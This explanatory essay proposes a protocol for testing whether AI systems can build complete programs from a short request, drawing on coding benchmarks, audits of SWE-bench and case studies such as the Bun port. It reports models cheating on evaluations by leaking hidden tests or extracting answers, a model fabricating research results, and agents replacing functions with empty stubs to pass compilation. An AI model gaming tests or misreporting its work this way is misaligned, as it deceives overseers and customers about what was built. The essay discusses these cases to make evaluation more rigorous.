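A tester can describe the same program in a paragraph or a long document, or give the system a working copy to imitate. These are different tests because they differ in who decides the program's details.

Two good teams given the village library's one-line request would build different programs, because they would fill its gaps differently. A fair check therefore has to accept any sensible choice the librarian hasn't ruled out.

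Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build a complete AI agent from a requirement in ordinary language. None came close to meeting the requirement. One recurring fault was overfitting, where the code handled the examples the coding agent could see but did badly on others. If a request contains examples, the acceptance tests should therefore use different ones.

Whoever writes a detailed specification makes most of the decisions. Zero2Repo, by Yang and colleagues, gives the agent a requirements document and an "interface contract", which fixes the names of functions and commands, what they accept and which errors they report. In one project, the agent builds a parser (a program that reads structured text) for a common type of configuration file. The user must be able to supply a custom converter for decimal numbers without changing how the parser reads whole numbers.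 The contract gives the exact form of the function call, and a test checks that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1 rather than the nearest binary fraction. The agent still has to design the program's internal structure, but it doesn't have to work out what a user would want.

When a system has to copy an existing program, the original developers have already made every decision, and the system can discover those decisions by running their program. ProgramBench and MirrorCode both work this way, without giving the system access to the original source code. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues compare running the original to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a particular command. Choosing the right questions takes skill, and a program with hundreds of options requires many of them. But the program's answers are always available and consistent, which is rarely true of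 a customer's. New software has no such source of answers because it starts with only a description in ordinary language, as *TestSuiteBench* (2026) points out.

| Instructions | Who settles the details | What a success is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| One-paragraph request | The system, by guessing or asking | Understanding what the customer needs, and engineering |
| Detailed specification | Whoever wrote the specification | Careful reading, and engineering |
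| Existing program to copy | The original developers | Careful investigation, and engineering |

The precision of the instructions seems to matter a great deal. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR estimated in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on its software tasks, which are not very precisely specified. The essay estimated that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler. The 12-hour figure has a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours, and the 100-hour figure is an informed impression. If both are roughly right, precise instructions made agents capable of jobs several times longer.

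The software test should use the short request, because the other two forms leave few gaps for the machine to fill. If a system fails, evaluators could try again with a detailed specification. If it then succeeds, it probably had trouble working out what the customer wanted.

### What the builder may use

"Build" should mean starting with an empty folder, because a partial project already contains much of the design. *ProjDevBench* (2026) classes tasks as easy when the agent completes a partial project and as hard when it creates the whole project.

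A rule about libraries is harder to write. A library is a package of reusable code, and almost all modern software depends on some. A human team building a booking app wouldn't write its own database, so banning libraries would make the test harder than the real job. With no restrictions, though, a system could download a free booking app and rename it. A workable rule is to allow any library a human team would normally use, but no package that does the main job. Yang and colleagues apply a rule like this in Zero2Repo, where they install the tools and libraries the project needs and block the original software.

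Marcus's criterion allows the system to talk to a non-expert user, so the test has to specify what that user may say. The user should be able to answer questions and describe what appears on the screen, but not suggest changes to the code. For example, the user may say "Readers should only be able to renew twice", because that describes what the library wants, but not "You are comparing the dates the wrong way round", because that does some of the debugging for the system. Some evaluators use a language model to play the user, which is cheaper, but then a system may fail because the simulated user described the job badly.

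Feedback from the acceptance tests also helps the builder. *SWE-AGI* (2026) lets agents submit a program repeatedly until it passes hidden tests, while Zero2Repo gives the agent no results. Real customers send work back, so some feedback is realistic. But each rejection reveals something about the tests, so evaluators should limit the number of rounds and report how many the system used.

Benchmarks differ widely in how much time and money they allow. Zero2Repo allows two hours per project and ProgramBench allows six. MirrorCode's public leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI reports that one large MirrorCode task took 19 days and cost $2,600, and that spending on many software benchmarks is only $1 to $10 per task, even when the task would take a person weeks.

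A tight time limit can turn a test of ability into a test of speed. In Zero2Repo, 28 of 306 runs reached the two-hour limit and scored zero, regardless of how much they had finished. The six-hour limit in ProgramBench made much less difference. Yang and colleagues found that agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. The obvious limit for the software test is the time and money the human team would have needed. If three programmers would take two months and charge $90,000, the system should get the same time and budget.

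The harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools, can change the result here, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 Zero2Repo projects with OpenAI's Codex harness and 12 with OpenCode. Yang and colleagues counted one run per project, so part of the gap may be luck.

### Marcus's criterion and the bets on it

The best-known pass mark for a test like this is the 10,000-line task in Marcus's 2022 open letter to Elon Musk. Marcus predicted that AI would still fail it in 2029. To pass, AI must "reliably" construct "bug-free" code "from natural language specification or by interactions with a non-expert user". He added that "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count."

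Musk would win $100,000 if AI could do three of the letter's five tasks in 2029. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems wouldn't be general. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa thought the bet was fair and matched the stake, and other backers brought the total to $500,000 within about a week. Musk hadn't replied by then and appears never to have accepted.

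Marcus used the criterion again on 30 December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and the sixth repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. If AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The other tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in a strange kitchen.

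The later bet fills in some of what the letter left open. The two men agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion and may take months to decide. The judges can count a task as feasible if it would take a modest amount of money and work, with suggested figures of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task. The ten tasks can't go to ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is fine. The bet appears to be unresolved as of October 2026.

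Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but neither says that about the software task alone. A system could fail the software task and still win the bet for Brundage, or pass it and fail too many of the others. The bet therefore provides a standard for passing the software test, but it doesn't support the idea that building software is enough to show generality.

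### Why "bug-free" is too strict

Suppose, for illustration, that good programmers leave one defect in every 1,000 lines of code they deliver. A 10,000-line program then contains ten defects on average. If the defects occur independently, the probability that the program has none is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000.

The team would have to cut its rate to one defect in about 14,400 lines to have an even chance of delivering a perfect program of that length. If "reliably" means 19 times out of 20, the rate would have to be about one in 195,000. Defects tend to cluster, so perfect programs are probably more common than this model implies, but the clustering would have to be extreme for ordinary teams to pass.

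In a comment on Marcus's letter, a reader similarly doubted that anyone could write 10,000 faultless lines without testing and correcting them. Marcus's wording doesn't forbid testing, and coding agents now routinely test their own work. But the calculation above is about defects that remain after testing, so allowing tests doesn't remove the problem. The demand for faultless code also conflicts with the letter's own definition of AGI, which requires only reliability comparable to a human's. A system could meet that definition by being more reliable than any programmer and still fail the software task.

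Other people have tried to soften "bug-free". A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as free of catastrophic bugs that leave the program essentially useless, then admitted that people sometimes fail to meet that standard too. The creator of a prediction market on Marcus's criterion, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called "bug-free" silly and untestable and added "reasonably". This is more sensible, but the verdict then depends on one person's idea of what is reasonable.

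Counting failed tests is more objective, but it doesn't measure how much a fault matters. Zero2Repo gives credit only if a program passes every test. GPT-6 Astra, in its best configuration, failed one project after passing 505 of 507 tests. Of the 121 failures with complete test results, 95 had passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI treats a similar case more generously. Its best copies of a bioinformatics toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used date command. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, while granting that they don't strictly solve the task. That seems fair for a rarely used command, but it wouldn't be if the failed test were for saving the user's work.

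The pass mark should therefore depend on the consequences of a program's faults. A program could fail if it loses data, gives a wrong answer in ordinary use, or stops the customer from doing something the request asked for, but not if a button is badly aligned. Human teams should build some of the same projects under the same rules to show how often competent people would fail.

### How many projects are enough

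A system that builds 60 good programs in 60 attempts may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.049. So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4.9%, or roughly one project in 20.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
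|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 17 (the size of Zero2Repo) | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 (the size of ProgramBench) | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the evaluators drew the projects at random from the programs the claim is about. Sixty successes with command-line tools put no limit on the likely failure rate for booking apps. A sample of 60 might also include only five projects of a particular kind. As the row for five successes shows, a system could succeed on all five and still fail almost half the time on projects of that kind.

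Repeated attempts can undo all of this. A system that succeeds half the time on a given project has a 98% chance of at least one success in six tries. If its developers submit only the best try, it looks almost perfect. Either only the first attempt should count, or the customer should have to choose among the attempts without help.

### A sample protocol

This protocol is an illustration. Nobody has adopted it, and another evaluator could reasonably change any of the numbers.

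1. State the claim: "From a short request, this system can build nearly any program that three competent programmers could deliver in three months." Name the definition of proto-AGI that a pass should support.
2. Freeze the model, its harness and its settings before anyone chooses the projects.
3. Ask 300 people in at least 20 occupations, most of them not programmers, to describe a program they would use. Three experienced developers estimate the work and remove anything the human team couldn't finish.
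4. Sort the requests into five kinds: records and bookings, calculation and simulation, games and graphics, programmers' tools, and software that controls devices or networks. Divide each kind into three sizes: up to two person-weeks, up to two person-months, and up to nine person-months. Draw four projects at random from each of the 15 groups, which makes 60.
5. Give the system a request of no more than one page. Before it starts, the customer and an independent analyst write a private specification and the acceptance tests.
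6. Let the system ask the customer questions. The customer may say what they want and what they see, but may not suggest code.
7. Start from an empty folder. Allow public libraries, but no package that does the main job. No person writes or edits the code. The limits on time and cost are the developers' estimates for the human team.
8. Count only the first attempt at each project. The customer may send the work back twice.
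9. Testers who don't know who built a program run the acceptance tests and then use the program for a week. It fails if it loses data, gives a wrong answer in ordinary use, or prevents something that the request asked for.
10. Have human teams build 15 of the projects, one from each group, under the same rules. This would take roughly three person-years of work and would probably be the largest cost.
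11. The system passes if it succeeds on at least 57 of the 60 projects, fails no more than one of any kind, and does at least as well as the human teams on the 15 they share. Three failures in 60 would still allow a true failure rate of about 12%, so the published result should include that figure.
12. Repeat each failed project with the private specification, to find out whether the system misjudged the request or couldn't build the program. This doesn't change the score.
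13. Publish all the requests, questions, answers, costs and results, including the failures.

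## Checking that the software does what was asked

Even with well-chosen projects, someone has to decide whether each program works. A grader can reject a program that would have satisfied the customer, or accept one that fails in its first week of use. In 2026 OpenAI found both kinds of mistake in coding benchmarks that AI companies had relied on to measure progress.

### Four ways to grade a program

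Hidden automated tests are the cheapest method. Evaluators write small programs that run the delivered software on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. They hide these tests so that the builder can't write code just to satisfy them. The tests cover only what their writer thought of, so any other fault goes unnoticed until a user runs into it. They can also be so strict that a working program fails, often over a name or format that the instructions never mentioned.

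If the task is to copy an existing program, evaluators can run the copy and the original on a huge number of inputs and compare the outputs. They don't have to work out the right answers in advance, because the original provides them. But if the original is, say, a payroll program that rounds a tax bill incorrectly, a copy with the same mistake passes and a copy that rounds correctly fails. Evaluators discover the error only if they investigate a mismatch and trace it to the original.

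Expert reviewers can notice that a booking screen is confusing or that a program lacks something every dentist needs. They also tend to be harsher than automatic tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations in one of METR's newer tasks, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But experts are slow, disagree with each other, and miss things that later reviewers find.

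Real users provide the most direct evidence of whether a program is useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that in October coding agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's tests would suggest much higher rates, since METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours in February. The models and tasks differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to mechanical grading, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

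Users are bad at noticing rare faults and security holes. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote clearly less secure programs than people without one, but were more likely to think their work was secure. A satisfied user may not learn about a security hole until someone steals the data.

### A program that passes every test

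Suppose a village library asks for software that will "charge 10p a day for late books, up to £2". An evaluator writes three tests, each with one late book, and two systems each deliver a program.

| Case | What the librarian wants | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: one book, 1 day late | 10p | 10p | 10p |
| Tested: one book, 5 days late | 50p | 50p | 50p |
| Tested: one book, 30 days late | £2 | £2 | £2 |
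| Untested: one book, 7 days late | 70p | 70p | Nothing |
| Untested: six books, 10 days late | £2 | £6 | Nothing |

Program B is a list of the three tested answers, and it charges nothing in any other case. Anyone who tries a fourth number will notice the error. Program A calculates the charge but applies the £2 limit to each book. The librarian meant £2 per reader, because she didn't want to scare away a family that forgot to return six picture books over the holidays.

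Program A's mistake is harder to catch because it follows from a reasonable interpretation of the request. If the evaluator interpreted the sentence the same way, more tests with single books wouldn't expose the problem. Someone has to ask the librarian, or watch her use the program when the family comes in.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each consists of a report of a bug or missing feature and the tests the project's developers wrote when they resolved it. The model is given the report and the old code but not the tests. Its change must pass the new tests without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. AI companies were soon routinely quoting scores on it.

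By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the slowdown was due to the models or the problems. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

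Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 benchmark problems they examined (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a solution that used a different one crashed before the tests could check what it did. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described one but tested all three. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

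The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the limit. The audit was also much better at finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. Problems with lenient tests would mostly be among the 362 that o3 solved consistently, and the audit didn't cover those.

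Three experts had approved every problem, so the original review had not been careless. Reviewers cannot easily tell that a test rejects good solutions until someone writes a good solution and the test rejects it.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model was trained on evaluation problems or their answers. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

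To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the developers' original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to produce the fix and its line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

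These results show that the models had seen at least some of the material. They don't show how much this raised their scores, although OpenAI found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

In the software test, contamination would show up as knowledge the system couldn't have got from the customer. Suppose the system's program for the village library has the same unusual table names as a publicly available library program, including a table for microfilm, which the village doesn't own. The system probably remembered that design, so its success would be weak evidence that it could build something new.

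### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a similar audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. Coding agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

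Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out requirements, as in the earlier benchmark. Others had misleading descriptions. The engineers also found many tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete solution. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. People may be better than agents at imagining what a test has left out.

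If 30% of the tasks were broken and models failed every broken one, no score could exceed 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed the missing requirements or remembered the answers. We can't tell these explanations apart from good programming using the score alone.

### One set of attempts, three scores

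Models can also cheat. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

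METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. It usually gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The result depends heavily on the longest tasks, and there are few of them.

A made-up example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. A model makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks and succeeds in seven. It also makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it completes two honestly, fails four honestly and cheats in four. Fitting METR's type of curve to these results gives three answers:

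| Treatment of the four cheating attempts | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 of 10 | About 7 hours |
| Discard them | 2 of 6 | About 9 hours |
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10 | About 57 hours |

In the last row, the model succeeds more than half the time even on the longest tasks, so the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the data. The 57-hour estimate comes from extending the curve far beyond those tasks.

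The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating attempts were counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule. It was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest one counts cheating as success, and it is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the enormous interval. The 11.3-hour figure counts every detected cheating attempt as a failure, but a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would still count as success in that figure. METR adds that the wording of the instructions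 can affect how often a model cheats.

The time people need for the tasks is also uncertain. When METR released this set of 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 had estimated times (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

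OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI itself acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own document on the model (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

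The software test should count a project as a failure if the system cheated. The customer asked for a booking app and didn't get one, whether or not the system could have built it. But this rule measures what the system delivers, so it may underestimate what the system can build.

### Security

A program can do everything the customer asked and still be unsafe. Suppose the library's catalogue has a search box, and the program puts a visitor's search text directly into a database command. A search for "Dickens" works, but a visitor who types part of a database command could get a list of every reader's address. The librarian didn't ask for protection against this because she didn't know it could happen.

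Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often agents make such mistakes. They collected 186 features from public projects in which human programmers had left a security hole and later fixed it. They removed each feature and asked agents to write it again, without mentioning security. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was safe. The best combination, the SWE-agent harness with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions were secure, so about four in five of the working ones had a security hole.

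These 186 tasks are harder than average, because the researchers chose features whose first versions by human programmers were all insecure too. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Claude 4 Sonnet is also old by the standards of late 2026. But the study clearly shows that a functional test reveals little about security. Telling the agents which kind of weakness to avoid made their code safer but cut the share of working solutions by seven percentage points.

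BaxBench, a benchmark that has models write the server side of web applications, is closer to the software test. Its evaluators attack the finished programs, and *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the attacks succeed against about half of the programs that work correctly.

Estimates of how often AI-written code has security weaknesses vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another in which 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub had a detectable weakness. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the code and searched for weaknesses, so neither figure should be treated as the general rate.

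Agents can also meet a task's visible requirements and still leave the software insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the failures it found into omission, inadequacy and introduction. An agent building the library's login page might use an unsafe function to store passwords (omission). It might recognise the need to limit login attempts but set the limit only on the main page, leaving another way in (inadequacy). Or it might build the login correctly but leave the database password in a configuration file that anyone can read (introduction). A tester who examines only the requested feature could easily miss the exposed password.

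Automatic security scanners are not enough. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that particular weaknesses in AI-written code were exploitable. Six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of the proven weaknesses. Models asked to review their own code identified 70 of 89 proven weaknesses, or 78.7%. A model's review is therefore an easy first check, although the tester should also measure how often it flags safe code.

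### Maintainability

Most programs change after delivery. Suppose the library raises its fine from 10p a day to 15p. The rate appears in one place in a well-organised program but in 14 in a badly organised one, where a programmer who changes only 13 of them leaves some borrowers with the old fine. Both programs behave identically at delivery, so no acceptance test then can tell them apart. An expert could see the difference by reading the code, but reading a whole program takes a long time.

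Early faults may also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents copy security weaknesses from existing code into the code they add. Agents search a project for patterns to follow, which usually keeps their work consistent. But if a pattern is unsafe, each copy could become a model for the next, and a weakness that did little harm in the first delivery might appear throughout the program a year later.

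### Checks to add, and what they cost

The most useful addition is to test the tests before the system starts work. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the old insecure version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. People then checked that each security test measured safety rather than one programmer's way of achieving it. For new software, testers could write a few deliberately faulty versions and at least two correct ones with different designs.

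This takes less work than repairing a benchmark once it is in wide use. OpenAI's two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers. The numbers of days below are rough guesses for a test with 60 projects, like the one in the sample protocol.

| Check | What it can catch | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests on correct and faulty versions | Tests that are too strict or too lenient | About three days per project, or 180 person-days |
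| Use new, private requests | Answers remembered from training | New customers and projects for each round, because published ones can't be reused |
| Read the logs of the system's work and isolate the hidden tests | Cheating | Several reviewers; METR needs at least one to two weeks for a whole evaluation |
| Have a model review the code, then a specialist attack the program | Security holes | About two days of a specialist's time per project, or 120 person-days |
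| Ask a programmer who is new to the code to make a change | Code that is hard to maintain | For 15 AI-built programs and 15 human-built ones, two days each, or 60 person-days |
| Let customers use the program for a month | Misunderstood requests and rare faults | Little paid work, but several weeks' delay |

The checks whose time is given in days add up to 360 person-days, or a little over a year and a half of one person's work. A tester without that much time could test the tests for every project and run the security and maintenance checks on a random third. With 20 projects, the estimated rate of security holes would be imprecise, but the tester would very likely notice if half the programs had one.

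## Comparing the test with what AI systems have built so far

Nobody appears to have run the software test as strictly as the sample protocol requires. The nearest evidence comes from a few very large programs that coding agents wrote in 2026, and from benchmarks that require writing a whole program rather than repairing one. Agents can clearly write far more working code than a dentist's booking app needs, but it is less clear that they could work out what the dentist wants the app to do.

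### Three large projects

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser called FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin presents the project as a test of how far agents can get with work that usually takes human teams months. Lin later told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026).

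*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a compiler that translates programs written in C into machine instructions. Carlini wanted it to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

The largest of the three projects was a port, meaning the conversion of an existing program from one programming language to another. The program, Bun, runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes with memory kept causing crashes (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had AI agents convert the whole program to Rust.

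| | FastRender browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Models | Several, including GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Running time | About a week for the longest run | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Amount of code | More than 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig to convert |
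| Reported cost | Trillions of tokens, no dollar figure | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |

Sumner thinks that three engineers who already knew Bun well would have needed about a year for the port. That is 36 person-months, four times the size of the largest project in the sample protocol. If his estimate is roughly right, size alone no longer stops agents from completing a project, at least for this kind of work.

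All three accounts come from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model he was using. He and the others also chose their own projects. Even if a project had been chosen at random, one success would be compatible with a failure rate of 95%. We can learn from these projects what agents can do when things go well, but very little about how often that happens.

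### What the agents had to work from

To prepare for moving Bun from Zig to Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out and listed how long the memory for each data field had to last. Sumner tried the guide and the list on three files before having the agents translate all 1,448. He wanted the result to look like a mechanical translation so that his team would still recognise their own program.

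Whenever the guide left something open, the old program determined the answer. Bun's developers had also written a test suite in a language that works with either version. On one Linux system, the suite runs 1,386,826 checks. The agents could therefore verify almost any piece of their work without asking anybody.

Carlini's brief was much shorter. He asked for an optimising compiler that had no dependencies and was compatible with GCC, an established free compiler. It had to compile the Linux kernel and produce code for several types of processor. He specified a few points of the internal design and left the rest to the agents.

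Even a short brief for a C compiler specifies a lot, because programmers already agree on what C programs should do. Carlini found high-quality test suites for the agents to use, and GCC provided a correct result to compare with. The comparison with GCC became essential when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. Before that, each agent could work on a different failing test, but the kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

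Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the agents could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until they found which files exposed the fault. Agents working on different sets of files could then fix different bugs at the same time. The method works only because a correct C compiler already exists.

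Lin's agents had the shortest goal, to build a web browser from scratch, but Willison reports that the project folder contained the official specifications for web pages, page styling and JavaScript. The agents also took screenshots of the pages they rendered and compared them with a reference image. Lin chose a browser partly because other people had already specified it thoroughly, but Cursor did not publish a test that the finished browser had to pass.

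### What people did

People wrote little of the code in these projects, but they did a lot of other work. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and feedback around the agents. He kept error messages short because long ones use up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Claude couldn't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks with stricter rules to prevent this.

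Sumner watched his agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he generally changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

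These reviewers were further copies of Claude, two for each agent that wrote code. They saw the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another component and then released it too early, so the component would have used memory that no longer belonged to it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error. This is a good method for anyone using coding agents, and a customer who can't program could also benefit from it if it were built into the system.

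Lin told Willison that nobody could steer the browser agents during a run, only stop them. But his team had already learned from failed designs how to organise the agents. When all the agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The team then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue.

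The browser run comes closest to meeting the sample protocol's rule that the customer may not help with the programming. Sumner and Carlini, by contrast, repeatedly worked out why their agents were failing and changed the conditions, which takes an experienced engineer. A dentist would not have noticed the empty stand-ins or known what to do about them.

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner thinks that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important, and that translation and rewriting are becoming natural jobs for AI. The Bun port, three months later, is a good example of such a job.

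### What worked and what failed

Sumner merged the Rust version once the full test suite passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. His team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Programmers often write assertions, lines that check whether something is true. Code inside Bun's Zig assertions always runs, but the agents chose a type of Rust assertion that is removed from the released version of a program, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions also added a file to a list, which led to a bug that more than a million checks did not catch. The developers' version of Bun worked correctly, but the released version never added the file, and for some projects this broke a feature that updates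 web pages during development.

The evidence that the port succeeded is very strong. The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version had, and in one demonstration it used 609 megabytes of memory where the old version used 6,745. It has had real users since June, when Anthropic began shipping it inside its coding tool Claude Code. Willison (2026) checked this in July by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

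Carlini's compiler is a more mixed case. It builds a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, compiles several well-known databases, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But for x86, one of those processor types, it calls GCC to compile the 16-bit startup code, because Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for that code and the agents' compiler produced more than 60. Its own tools for the last stages of building a program were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. The programs the compiler produces also run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

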